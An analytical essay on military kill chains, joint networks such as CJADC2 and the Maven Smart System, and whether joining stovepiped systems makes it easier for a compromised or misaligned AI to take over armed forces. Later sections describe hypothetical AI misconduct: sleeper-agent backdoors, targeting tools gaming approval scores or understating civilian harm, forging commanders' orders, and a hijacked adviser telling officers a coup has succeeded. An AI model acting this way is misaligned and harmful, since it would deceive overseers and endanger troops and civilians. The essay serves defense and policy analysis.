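# Joint military networks, combat clouds and the risk that one compromised or misaligned AI could command them

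## How armed forces pass information and orders

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people and systems used to exercise it. Much of the daily work is receiving reports from sensors and units and sending orders to the units that will act on them. For decades these messages have run over systems that each service bought for itself, many of which cannot read each other's data. The United States, Ukraine and NATO are now connecting their systems, and adding AI that sorts the data and suggests what to do with it, so that they can act faster than an enemy. Connecting the systems may also remove an accidental safeguard, because an AI that an enemy has taken over, or that pursues aims its operators never intended, cannot easily give orders to a weapon whose system it has no connection to.

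Battle management is the part of command and control that directs activities while an operation is under way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes the two terms in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). A general exercises command and control by deciding that missile launchers matter more than bridges this week and giving a squadron the job of hunting them. An officer who sends one of the squadron's bombers after a particular launcher that afternoon is doing battle management. The officer's job is well suited to software because much of it is matching targets with aircraft that are close enough and have the right bomb and enough fuel. In *Winning the Kill Chain Competition* (2023), Penney urged the US Air Force to automate much of this work.

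### One target, passed by hand

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, it has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose that a truck carrying a missile launcher pulls out of a barn, and that the force hunting it has sensors, headquarters and guns on separate systems. (The truck is invented, but the steps are the doctrinal ones.)

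After a satellite photographs the truck, someone has to find it in the picture, and that doesn't always happen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that before the Pentagon had AI to take the first look, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. It also cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

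The next step, the fix, is to confirm what the truck is and locate it precisely enough to aim at. The analyst who spotted it works on an intelligence network. The drone that could take a closer look reports to another unit on another network, so the analyst reads the coordinates off one screen and types them into a second, or phones the other unit. The drone then tracks the truck. If it loses the truck behind a hill, the staff must repeat the fix and may first have to find the truck again.

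The target step can take the longest. Staff officers choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, and get approval from whoever has the authority to give it. To engage, they send an order to a crew, who have to receive and understand it. If the crew is an artillery battery, someone types the coordinates again into the battery's own computer. The staff then use a drone or satellite to assess the damage and decide whether to strike again.

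The Pentagon calls this retyping the "swivel chair" method, after the analyst who turns from one display to the next. It slows work down, and analysts can get a digit wrong whenever they retype a coordinate. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) found that errors could occur throughout the US Army's manual firing process, from collecting the data to granting permission to fire.

How much time it costs depends on the target. Benitez (2017), in *It’s About Time*, gives the timings of an American strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003: a reported sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber rerouted at 2:48, a crater by 3. So roughly four fifths of the hour had gone before the bomber turned. (Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December. A fast chain is no better than the report that starts it.)

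Planned strikes move far more slowly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle for planning a day of air missions. Retyping accounts for only part of that time, because planners also have to match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refueling tankers. They still do much of the work in spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, and a mix-up between two versions of a file can get civilians or friendly troops killed.

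### Why the systems stay apart

A stovepipe is a system built for one service or task that does not readily exchange data with others. Kennedy School Review's *Harnessing Data at the Speed of War* attributes stovepipes to purchasing, because each American service and agency develops and buys its own systems and the user has to make them work together. The essay gives the example of a Navy captain who can plan a whole vacation with ordinary consumer software but at sea has to piece the situation together from scores of separate systems.

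GAO similarly found that the Pentagon had long cared more about each weapon's performance than about whether it could connect to others, and that contractors supplied proprietary designs and interfaces that make later connection harder. As a result, two systems may record the same truck in different formats, or one may send its data over a radio link that the other cannot receive.

Secrecy rules are a separate, deliberate barrier to sharing data. Data at each classification level may have to stay on certain networks, and once an official has marked something as closed to foreigners, the mark is hard to remove even when sharing would help. If the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but those two have none with each other, American commands cannot put them on the same network. Classification boundaries are meant to keep intruders out, while incompatible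 file formats may do so only by accident.

Military plans to network entire forces predate current AI. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed "network-centric warfare", in which a force draws its strength from the links among its sensors, commanders and weapons. Hammes, in *War Isn’t A Rational Business*, read them as promising total dominance to whoever owned the networks, and objected to reasoning about war from business studies. Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the idea at book length in *Network Centric Warfare*. Cebrowski later ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, and in his foreword to its *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* he cited progress in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Pentagon meanwhile planned a Global Information Grid, one worldwide network for all its forces, but in 2006 GAO judged the Pentagon's management poorly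 suited to building one. In 2019 the Pentagon tried again with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a concept for connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It added allies in 2023 and renamed the concept CJADC2, with the first C standing for "Combined".

### The same target on a joined network

A force whose systems connect could attack the truck through a joined chain. In Penney's version of that chain, a satellite finds the target and passes it to an airborne sensor, which fixes and tracks it. The sensor passes it to a battle manager on the ground, who tasks a bomber, and another airborne sensor checks the damage. Nobody retypes anything, because the machines are connected by a data layer (shared software that puts data from many systems into one form applications can use). If the enemy shoots down the airborne sensor, a different one can take its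 place, which a fixed chain doesn't allow. Penney was describing an ambition, and she wrote that most kill chains in 2023 could not cross the boundaries between services, systems or networks. She also didn't want every system connected to every other all the time.

Parts of the joined chain now exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that once a human approves a strike, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-based command software, sends the target data and fire order directly to the computer system that controls Army and Marine artillery, which removes the last round of typing. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Some of that evidence comes from exercises, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but even a tenth of the gain would explain why commanders want the system.

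Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Some personnel still have to switch between separate systems' screens, however. In October, Williams (2026) reported in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* that the US Army and its Pacific partners were getting closer to putting their data on a single screen but had not yet done so.

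### What a node is able to do

A node is any point in a network that sends, receives or processes data or orders, such as a server, a headquarters, a drone or an AI agent. To say that two nodes are "connected" leaves open what either can do to the other. Four powers need separating:

- Seeing data: the node can read that there is a truck at these coordinates.
- Changing data: it can move the truck on everyone's map, or relabel it as a school bus.
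- Recommending an action: it can propose that a particular bomber strike the truck.
- Tasking: it can order the bomber to go.

A network can hand out the first power freely and the last one sparingly. U.S. Air Force doctrine already works roughly like this. Nodes exchange target information over common data links, but the authority to engage goes to the particular node that has the best picture and direct communications with the weapon's operators. The air commander may redirect aircraft under his or her own control, and for anyone else's should get the approval of the commander they belong to. A small made-up network on those lines might look like this:

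| Node | Sees the truck | Changes its record | Recommends a strike | Tasks the bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery battery | Yes | No | No | No |
| Navy ship | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone crew | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI planning tool | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Air operations center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five nodes can see the truck, but only one can send the bomber. A node's taskable share is the fraction of the whole force that it can order to act. Existing software can give users different levels of access. Maven, for instance, restricts what users see according to their role or clearance, which helped NATO members join a 2023 exercise that used it, as Probasco describes.

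The columns overlap in practice, however. The drone crew cannot task the bomber, but if it enters the wrong coordinates and nobody checks them against another sensor, it has in effect chosen where the bomb lands. Recommending can also become tasking in effect when people have too little time to disagree. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split those evenly and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. That may be plenty of time to identify a tank in an open field, but it is not much time to work out whether what looks like a truck is a school bus.

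A node on a military network can also be technically able to do things that doctrine does not permit. When services use separate systems, an officer who wants to use another service's aircraft has to ask a person, who can refuse. On a joined network, whether the request is refused may depend on a software setting, and anyone who can change that setting can change who gives orders.

### Compromised and misaligned AI

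The AI planning tool in the table could become dangerous if it were compromised or misaligned. A compromised AI is one that an outsider or insider has altered, deceived or taken over. An intruder might rewrite part of the tool, or feed it doctored images until it mistakes a bus for a launcher. A misaligned AI pursues aims its operators did not intend, even though no one has tampered with it. For example, developers who want good targets might train the tool on a score that rises whenever the staff approve one of its targets. The tool may then learn to describe doubtful targets in whatever terms win approval.

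Compromise and misalignment require different defenses. Keeping intruders out and verifying logins helps against compromise but does much less against misalignment, because the misaligned tool is the authorized software, running on the right server with a valid login. Testing the tool before it enters service might reveal a bad goal but cannot catch an intruder who breaks in later. The categories can also overlap, since a misaligned AI might break into other systems, and any AI it altered there would be compromised.

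What either kind of AI can do directly depends on its node's permissions. Under those in the table, the planning tool can only recommend, and someone in the air operations center has to accept the recommendation before the bomber moves. If the center lets the tool task the bomber directly, to save those 72 seconds, nobody has to approve the order first.

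## The argument that incompatible systems protect against takeover

A planning tool that can task one bomber could kill a lot of people, but it could not take over an army. Takeover would mean that an AI, working for an intruder or toward aims of its own, directed enough of a force that the rest could not stop it. The case for thinking that incompatible systems make this harder rests on four premises:

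1. An intruder has to compromise separate systems separately. Control of the Navy's planning software gives no control of the Army's artillery computers.
2. Integration joins those systems through shared data, logins and tasking tools, so access to one can become access to many.
3. An AI will sit at the junction, because all the data arrive there and people can't read them fast enough.
4. Units will act on what comes from the junction without an independent check.

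If all four premises are true, an attacker who would otherwise have to break into many separate systems needs to break into only the AI once they are integrated. If the AI is misaligned, no break-in is needed. The argument holds even if the separate systems are badly secured, so long as an integrated force is easier to take over than a divided one. But it needs all four premises. For example, if gunners checked each order against something the AI could not alter, they would block a takeover even on a fully integrated network.

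### Breaking in one system at a time

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described the general principle in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact only weakly. One of his examples was a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, but differences between rooms last for days.

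A stovepiped force is a bit like that building. A corrupted target list in an air operations center can spoil the center's own plans within minutes, but it reaches the artillery only as fast as people can phone and retype it, and one of them may notice an error such as coordinates in the middle of a lake. Simon's walls slow heat without stopping it, and stovepipes likewise mostly delay the spread. They probably protect less well than the comparison suggests, because an intruder, unlike heat, looks for the thinnest wall.

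The argument also depends on the systems having different weaknesses. Two systems that cannot exchange a target record may still run the same commercial software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit of Pentagon weapons under development, notes that many weapons depend on commercial and open-source code and inherit its flaws. An intruder who knows of a flaw in the shared software can use it against both systems, even though their file formats are incompatible.

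Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect shared flaws to become more common. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a country, they suppose that one AI project pulls far ahead of the others in weapons research. Its AI might then design most military systems and, if rushed, reuse the same software across them. A handful of flaws could let an attacker into most of the autonomous force, even if no network connected it. They also argue that a group whose AI was much better at hacking than anyone else's could find flaws in many different systems at the same time. With enough AI labor, attacking 20 systems might require only more computing power, instead of something like 20 skilled teams.

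Separate systems would still cause such an attacker trouble. Each break-in is another chance for someone to notice, and a takeover needs most of them to stay hidden until the end. Some systems have no live connection to attack, although GAO warned that an intruder may still get in through a USB stick or compact disc. So the premise holds to the extent that the systems differ in their flaws, suppliers and administrators. An intruder with an even chance of breaking into each of five unrelated systems would get into all five about one time in 32. If all five shared the same flaw, the chance could be one in two.

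### Moving from one system to the next

There is better evidence that networks let intruders spread. GAO concluded that an attacker who gets into one system on a military network may be able to reach any other system on it, and many officials told the auditors that less protected systems put weapons on the same networks at risk. GAO gave a civilian example, the 2013 theft of data on 41 million customers of the retailer Target. The intruders got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. Target's payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with a system they could reach.

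If the Pentagon links a well-protected new weapon to an older, poorly protected one, the new weapon takes on some of the old one's risk. This makes the transition to a joined force risky, because the military will make these connections long before it retires the last of its old equipment.

A defender of integration can answer that reaching a system is different from commanding it. An intruder who enters through a supply database might see where the bombers are but be unable to give them orders. Zero trust, which checks every request wherever it comes from, is meant to enforce such limits everywhere.

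That answer is right in principle, but it depends on the permissions being hard to steal. In one test that GAO reviewed, the system limited users by role but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password and log in with the administrator's powers. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious one. And a joined force often has a single login service where a divided one had many, so whoever controls that service can grant permissions across the whole force. Good design can keep a joined network divided where it matters, but someone has to fund and maintain those divisions, whereas incompatible systems already have some of them.

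### The AI at the junction

Armed forces have already started using AI at the points where they combine their data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses tools that read large amounts of military data and recommend actions. It notes that Maven reportedly uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the Pentagon has recently used such tools in operations in Iran.

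In the memo's illustration, AI agents combine intercepted enemy conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. When an analyst picks one, the system matches it with aircraft and munitions. If the target is about to move, the system works out new options using only what is already nearby. This job would be hard to do anywhere except where the systems connect, because it requires combining information that they used to hold separately.

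Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways such a system could go wrong. An enemy could corrupt its training data or plant a "sleeper agent", a hidden behavior that stays dormant in testing until something triggers it in the field. Even without enemy involvement, a system rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to select minor ones that are easy to confirm, and one that learns to give answers its operators like might understate the expected harm to civilians. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with frontier models. The memo presents their effect on military operations as plausible but gives no battlefield case.

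Incompatible systems protect better against a misaligned AI than against its operators' mistakes. In a divided force, the AI would have to get out of the system it was given and break into the others before it could command them, whereas on a joined network the operators themselves install it where the systems connect.

Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several independent suppliers, but warns that if all the suppliers build their products with AI from the same project, that project could still subvert everything they sell. Several AIs with different origins at the junction could check each other's recommendations, and an intruder would have to fool or compromise more than one. However, commanders have good reasons to want the best system everywhere. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military has several AI advisers to choose from, but most personnel end up using the most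 capable one.

Existing rules do little to prevent this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers weapons that select or attack targets with some independence, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it leaves out AI that only advises. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the broader criticism that no rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military, though such systems might one day command entire battalions.

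### Acting without a second look

The claim that units will act without an independent check is the weakest of the four at present. Most weapons still have human crews, and Forethought concedes that military systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to make a coup possible. Crews can refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. If an AI ordered an American battery to shell Washington, the crew would presumably call to confirm the order first.

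A less outrageous order might not prompt one. Suppose an intruder has altered a decision-support system so that it misidentifies an allied supply depot as an enemy one. The system ranks the depot third on a list of 40 targets, with a high confidence score and a low estimate of civilian harm. An analyst selects it and asks for strike options, which the same system provides. A military lawyer and a commander then weigh the system's estimate of civilian harm against its estimate of the target's value. Three people have approved the strike, all relying only on information the system selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that compromise or misalignment can directly affect decisions to use force while a human remains formally in control.

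They expect habit to make the problem worse. Operators tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, especially in a hurry (automation bias), and to accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. After enough correct recommendations, they may also lose the skill to assess targets themselves. The memo proposes that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the process and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. Accountability may encourage people to look harder, but it does not give them any other evidence. A forward observer who can see the depot would provide an independent check, which a second screen cannot do if it draws on the same data layer.

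The sociologist Charles Perrow explains why such checks tend to disappear in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his study of nuclear plants, chemical works and other risky systems. He called a system tightly coupled when its steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little slack or chance to pause. People can often improvise a buffer when something goes wrong in a loosely coupled system, but the designers of a tightly coupled one have to plan the buffers in advance. An analyst retyping coordinates between two screens is a buffer that nobody planned. The analyst adds some errors and catches others, but above all takes time, during which somebody may phone to say that the depot is friendly. A force that automates the retyping has to design a replacement for that buffer.

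Perrow wrote about accidents, in which small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. His theory gives a reason to expect bad orders to travel faster through a tightly coupled force. It doesn't show that anyone could control such a force, which a takeover would require. Perrow also observed that safety devices add complexity and sometimes cause accidents, so adding automatic checks may not help.

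The strongest reply is to keep human crews, who can refuse unlawful orders, but this works only while the crews remain. Forethought expects military competition to replace many of them with autonomous weapons, which would refuse an unlawful order only if their makers had successfully trained them to.

### How much of a force is enough

A takeover could succeed with only part of the force. According to Forethought, past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (units of several hundred soldiers each) when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. A hacker could seize some autonomous systems and disable others so that they couldn't intervene.

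This counts against integration, because disabling the rest of a force is easier when one network reaches all of it. But it also weakens the case for keeping systems incompatible. If a few battalions are enough for a takeover, one service's system may already control enough weapons, and its incompatibility with the other services' systems protects much less than it seems to.

Forethought mainly considers human plotters, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, who use AI as a tool. Much of the technical reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself, because a software flaw works the same way whoever exploits it, and such an AI would already have the hacking skills that a human plotter has to obtain.

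The political reasoning applies less well to a misaligned AI. Officers are used to obeying a head of state. A coup with few troops also depends on everyone else deciding that it has won and standing aside, which they would have less reason to do for a machine that had openly rebelled. A misaligned AI would probably need to forge orders from real commanders or work through a person. Forethought considers the second possibility. Plotters who relied on an AI that was hiding its aims might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from them.

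In another of its scenarios, the plotters hijack hardly any weapons. They hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The officers stand aside because they all get the same advice. An AI acting for itself could do something similar with forged news of an order from above. Incompatible weapons would not protect against this, although a second adviser from another supplier might.

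Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Small groups of autonomous weapons could each report to a different officer, so that a general could command many of them only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought also suggests remote off-switches that do not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

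These measures need some changes to work against an AI acting for itself. Requiring five officers to approve an order is a good defense against one ambitious general, but a poor one against an AI that writes the briefing all five read, and useless against an AI that has all five logins. The limit on the share of the force that can be tasked has to apply to every node, including software, as well as to people. An off-switch should help against either threat if the AI cannot interfere with it. Forethought's proposal to share powerful AI widely to prevent a monopoly would do little about misalignment, since everyone would receive a copy of the same misaligned model.

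### The case for joining the systems anyway

Nobody designed stovepipes as a defense, so nobody tests them as barriers or repairs them when they fail. A commander who relies on them may be relying on separation that doesn't exist. Experts and testers told GAO's auditors that weapons programs had generally not understood the many ways information flowed in and out of their own systems. Several program officials thought their weapons were safer because they weren't directly connected to the internet, and overlooked other ways in, such as radio and radar receivers.

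The individual systems have also been easy to break into. Pentagon testers found flaws serious enough to endanger the mission in nearly every major weapon program they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though one Pentagon test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined enemy can spend months on a password. GAO was describing weapons still in development, and their makers may have fixed some of these flaws before delivery. But in one program, testers found that the makers had corrected only one of 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment.

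GAO's later findings show progress, but not enough to make the old barriers look reliable. In 2021 it found programs whose contracts omitted cybersecurity requirements or stated them unclearly, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. In June 2025 GAO wrote to the defense secretary that weak cybersecurity practices were still among the Pentagon's unresolved problems, MeriTalk reported. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, rated six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and blamed the shortfalls mainly on cyber weaknesses. Only 30 percent were rated survivable over the previous nine years, so survivability may be improving, although 12 systems are too few to be sure.

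A joined network could be easier to defend. In GAO's review, one test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another team rebooted a system, briefly putting it out of action, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system had an intrusion alarm that correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention. With shared monitoring, one skilled team could watch many systems and notice the same stolen login being used in two of them. DOT&E found in fiscal 2022 that even partial zero trust, when used by well-trained defenders, could help commands keep operating through a cyberattack.

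A network could also speed up security fixes. Officials in one program told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Some deployed weapons can get new software only when they return to certain places. A network could deliver a fix to all of them at once, though the fix would still need to be tested to make sure it doesn't stop an aircraft from flying.

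These advantages are large, but they apply mostly to compromise. Monitoring is less likely to catch a misaligned AI, because its traffic would look normal. Intruders could also target the defenders' own tools. If they took over a channel that can deliver repairs to every weapon, they could use it to install their own software on all of them, so that channel needs stronger protection than any of the systems it serves.

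Accidents can also happen when systems do not work together. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opens with a fictional case set in 2035. A commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers after what looks like an enemy tank. One drone identifies it as an enemy tank, while the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents either drone from checking with a human, and their batteries are running low. The study argues that groups of autonomous systems can create dangers that testing each one alone would not reveal, and that forces need common standards for how their machines behave around each other as well as for how they communicate.

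Incompatible systems also cause more mundane problems. In August 2024 the US Navy failed to complete a test of a networked glide bomb, partly because of the weather and partly because, as DOT&E reported, the two types of aircraft were on incompatible versions of the same data link network. Nobody was hurt, but in a war the same sort of failure could leave troops without support or get them killed by their own side. Defenders of integration can fairly say that these problems recur in ordinary operations, while no AI has ever taken over an army. A force that stays divided may also lose to a faster enemy, which is a serious risk to accept for protection against a takeover that may never happen.

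The two drones complicate that case. Their disagreement is the only sign that something is wrong. If both had used the same manufacturer's recognition software, or had taken the label "enemy tank" from a shared data layer, they would have agreed and might have killed a friendly crew. A common standard could require them to hold fire when they disagree without requiring them to identify targets in the same way. Armed forces could adopt common data formats while keeping different suppliers, separate administrators and a human source of information outside the network. They would then remove the incompatibility but keep most of the protection it happened to provide, though they would lose some speed and have to pay for several systems where one would do.

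## The Pentagon's joint command effort and the Maven Smart System

CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for joining its forces' systems, is a concept rather than a piece of software, and the services and commands build or buy most of what it requires. An intruder or a misaligned AI could only reach the software they use. Over the past two years, more and more of them have started using the same product, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American data company Palantir.

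### One concept, many projects

Each of the three military departments has its own project under the concept. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is meant to let commanders direct Air Force and Space Force units from widely scattered sites. The Navy's Project Overmatch works on reliable communications for ships spread across an ocean. The Army's Project Convergence is a series of large field trials. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* shows soldiers taking part in one at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026.

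The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2, its joint command effort, as a way to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Later Pentagon briefings described CJADC2 more vaguely, as a "warfighting function" and as an art and science of decision-making, and stressed that it had no single end state. In January 2023 GAO's *Battle Management* found the Pentagon still in the early stages of defining it. In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first working version existed, according to Demarest's *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (2024). The team coordinating the effort did not finish its list of what a CJADC2 system should be able to do until October 2024.

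The list's 12 functions go well beyond sharing data. Some involve observation, such as tracking a target over time and across domains. Others involve recommendations, such as generating courses of action and selecting the best. One covers distributing control over forces and managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. A node that performed this function would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that could task a bomber, because it could change who else is allowed to task bombers. The list does not require a single system to perform all 12 functions, and in 2024 none did.

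### What GAO's auditors found

GAO spent more than two years on its April 2025 report. Its auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the services, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. They did not test software, so the audit is strongest on how the Pentagon managed the effort, and its performance figures come from the officials who used the tools.

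The main finding was that the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which purchases served CJADC2 or for measuring progress toward it. Its documents included a strategy, an implementation plan and two campaign plans, but Air Force officials and some officials at the commands said these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2.

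Those projects had multiplied, and GAO listed eight commands that each had a large data-sharing effort. Indo-Pacific Command was building the Joint Fires Network, which gives planners in different services a common view of targets. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and European Command had separate environments for sharing information with allies. Some of this variety made sense, since a logistics dashboard and a targeting network do different jobs. But the commands worked largely in isolation and seldom shared what they learned from experiments, so GAO warned that they might spend time on problems that others had already solved.

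A military service can decide how secret its data are, but that doesn't give it authority to move data from one classification level to another. Officials named such transfers among the largest causes of delay. One secret database important for cooperation with Australia and Britain was marked as closed to all foreigners. The team coordinating CJADC2 told GAO that these classification problems were beyond its remit, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of no one else working on a solution.

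The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the one about a framework, arguing that a review process it was already introducing would be enough. In July 2026 GAO still listed the framework recommendation as open.

This looks like waste to a commander, but it is mildly reassuring to someone worried about takeover, because an intruder would have faced many projects with different managers and, at least in part, different software. CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon would never have a single data repository or integration layer. But officials at several organizations were already worried about depending on one supplier, because they had seen the CDAO use one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor, but the description fits Palantir, since the CDAO was paying for the Maven licenses at the time.

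### How Maven became the common tool

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with software. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The command software grew largely out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers, programmers and testers practiced finding targets, choosing among them and firing, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. The programmers then revised the software, and the cycle repeated roughly every 90 days. Probasco reports that in one case soldiers noticed a change in the weather had made a recognition algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it.

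Other services joined the exercises and connected their own tools. Although Maven is associated with Palantir, at least 21 companies had contributed software to it by 2024. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said that Maven had succeeded because it "has very little structure", and she doubted that it would have grown so fast as a formal program. A corps with a problem and a quick contract produced a system that other headquarters asked for, while few people used the plans that the CJADC2 team wrote.

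The CDAO ran a second series, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, on live operational networks about every three months. In one experiment, it joined two large data systems so that planners at Central Command could immediately see whether a plan would run short of supplies. Previously, the planners had collected the logistics information separately and combined it with the operational plan in slides.

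### From a yellow box to a strike order

Suppose the truck with the missile launcher pulls out of its barn again, this time in an area watched by a headquarters that uses Maven. A computer-vision model scanning live drone video finds and labels the truck, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's map. The map can also show radar tracks, intercepted signals, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

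The analyst decides whether the label is right. If it is, a few clicks turn the detection into an entry in the targeting workflow. "Left click, right click, left click," said Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as he demonstrated this. "Magically, it becomes a detection." He was giving a presentation in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

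Next, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or guns that could hit the truck. CSIS says the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike before picking one. In the version that the 18th Airborne Corps used, the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The user can then order the strike without leaving the screen and watch the result through the same sensors. For artillery, the approved order goes straight to the computer that controls the guns.

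So people make at least three decisions: whether the object is a target, which weapon to use, and whether to fire. A soldier or pilot then has to carry out the order. Maven's designers kept the Army's existing approval steps and made them faster. These human steps limit what the software can do alone, but everyone who approves may be relying on the same picture, as with the misidentified supply depot.

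Palantir supplies language models alongside this sequence through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS lists three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use a command's own information and software tools, and Maven Logic lets staff who can't program build functions that run on a language model. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into Maven and then to an agent, which recommended next steps. A 2023 demonstration of features that Palantir was still planning showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield, receiving several courses of action and advancing parts of one from the same window.

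In the terms used earlier, these agents see data and recommend actions, but CSIS describes none that orders a strike by itself. Their recommendations may be harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the video to see whether it contains a truck. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that language models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An analyst can't confirm an intention by looking more closely at the video, and anyone who doubted the agent's answer would have to repeat much of the work it was meant to save by going back through many of the detections.

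Maven has a portal for requests to share information with allies. It includes a library of disclosure policy run by a language model and can automatically send releasable material to partner networks. The portal could speed up a notoriously slow process and help with the classification problem, which nobody was responsible for solving. But it also gives AI a role in operating one of the few deliberate barriers between networks. If the model misread the rules, or an intruder altered them, the portal could send secrets to partner networks without anyone having to breach the barrier.

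Until 2026, all of Maven's language-model functions ran on Anthropic's Claude, because no other leading developer had its models on the classified networks. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said it would not happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

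Models from several suppliers could check each other, as the last section argued, but a military command that only replaces one model with another still depends on a single model at any time. Users would also access every model through the same Palantir platform, so an intruder in the platform could alter every model's output.

### How much faster, and how anyone knows

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Stanley said that people used to have to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems, and that Maven had reduced these to one. Stanley's September figure, quoted earlier, was slightly different, so the number probably varies by headquarters. Cukor's percentages sound more like a way of making a point than a measurement, and both men have led the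 effort, so they may have an interest in promoting it. But their account fits the description of the swivel-chair method from GAO, which had no such interest.

The best-known figure is Probasco's comparison, mentioned earlier, of 20 people with more than 2,000 in 2003. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Most of the interviewees had helped build Maven and had reason to be proud of it. The 20 people worked against practice targets, which don't shoot back. Computers, drones and satellite links also improved over the 20 years between the two cases, so Maven deserves only part of the credit for the smaller cell.

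In 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible without it, according to CSIS. The opening day of a war is an unusual test because planners have presumably chosen many of the targets in advance. According to Stanley's remarks in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the total over the first 38 days was 13,000, which averages about 340 a day.

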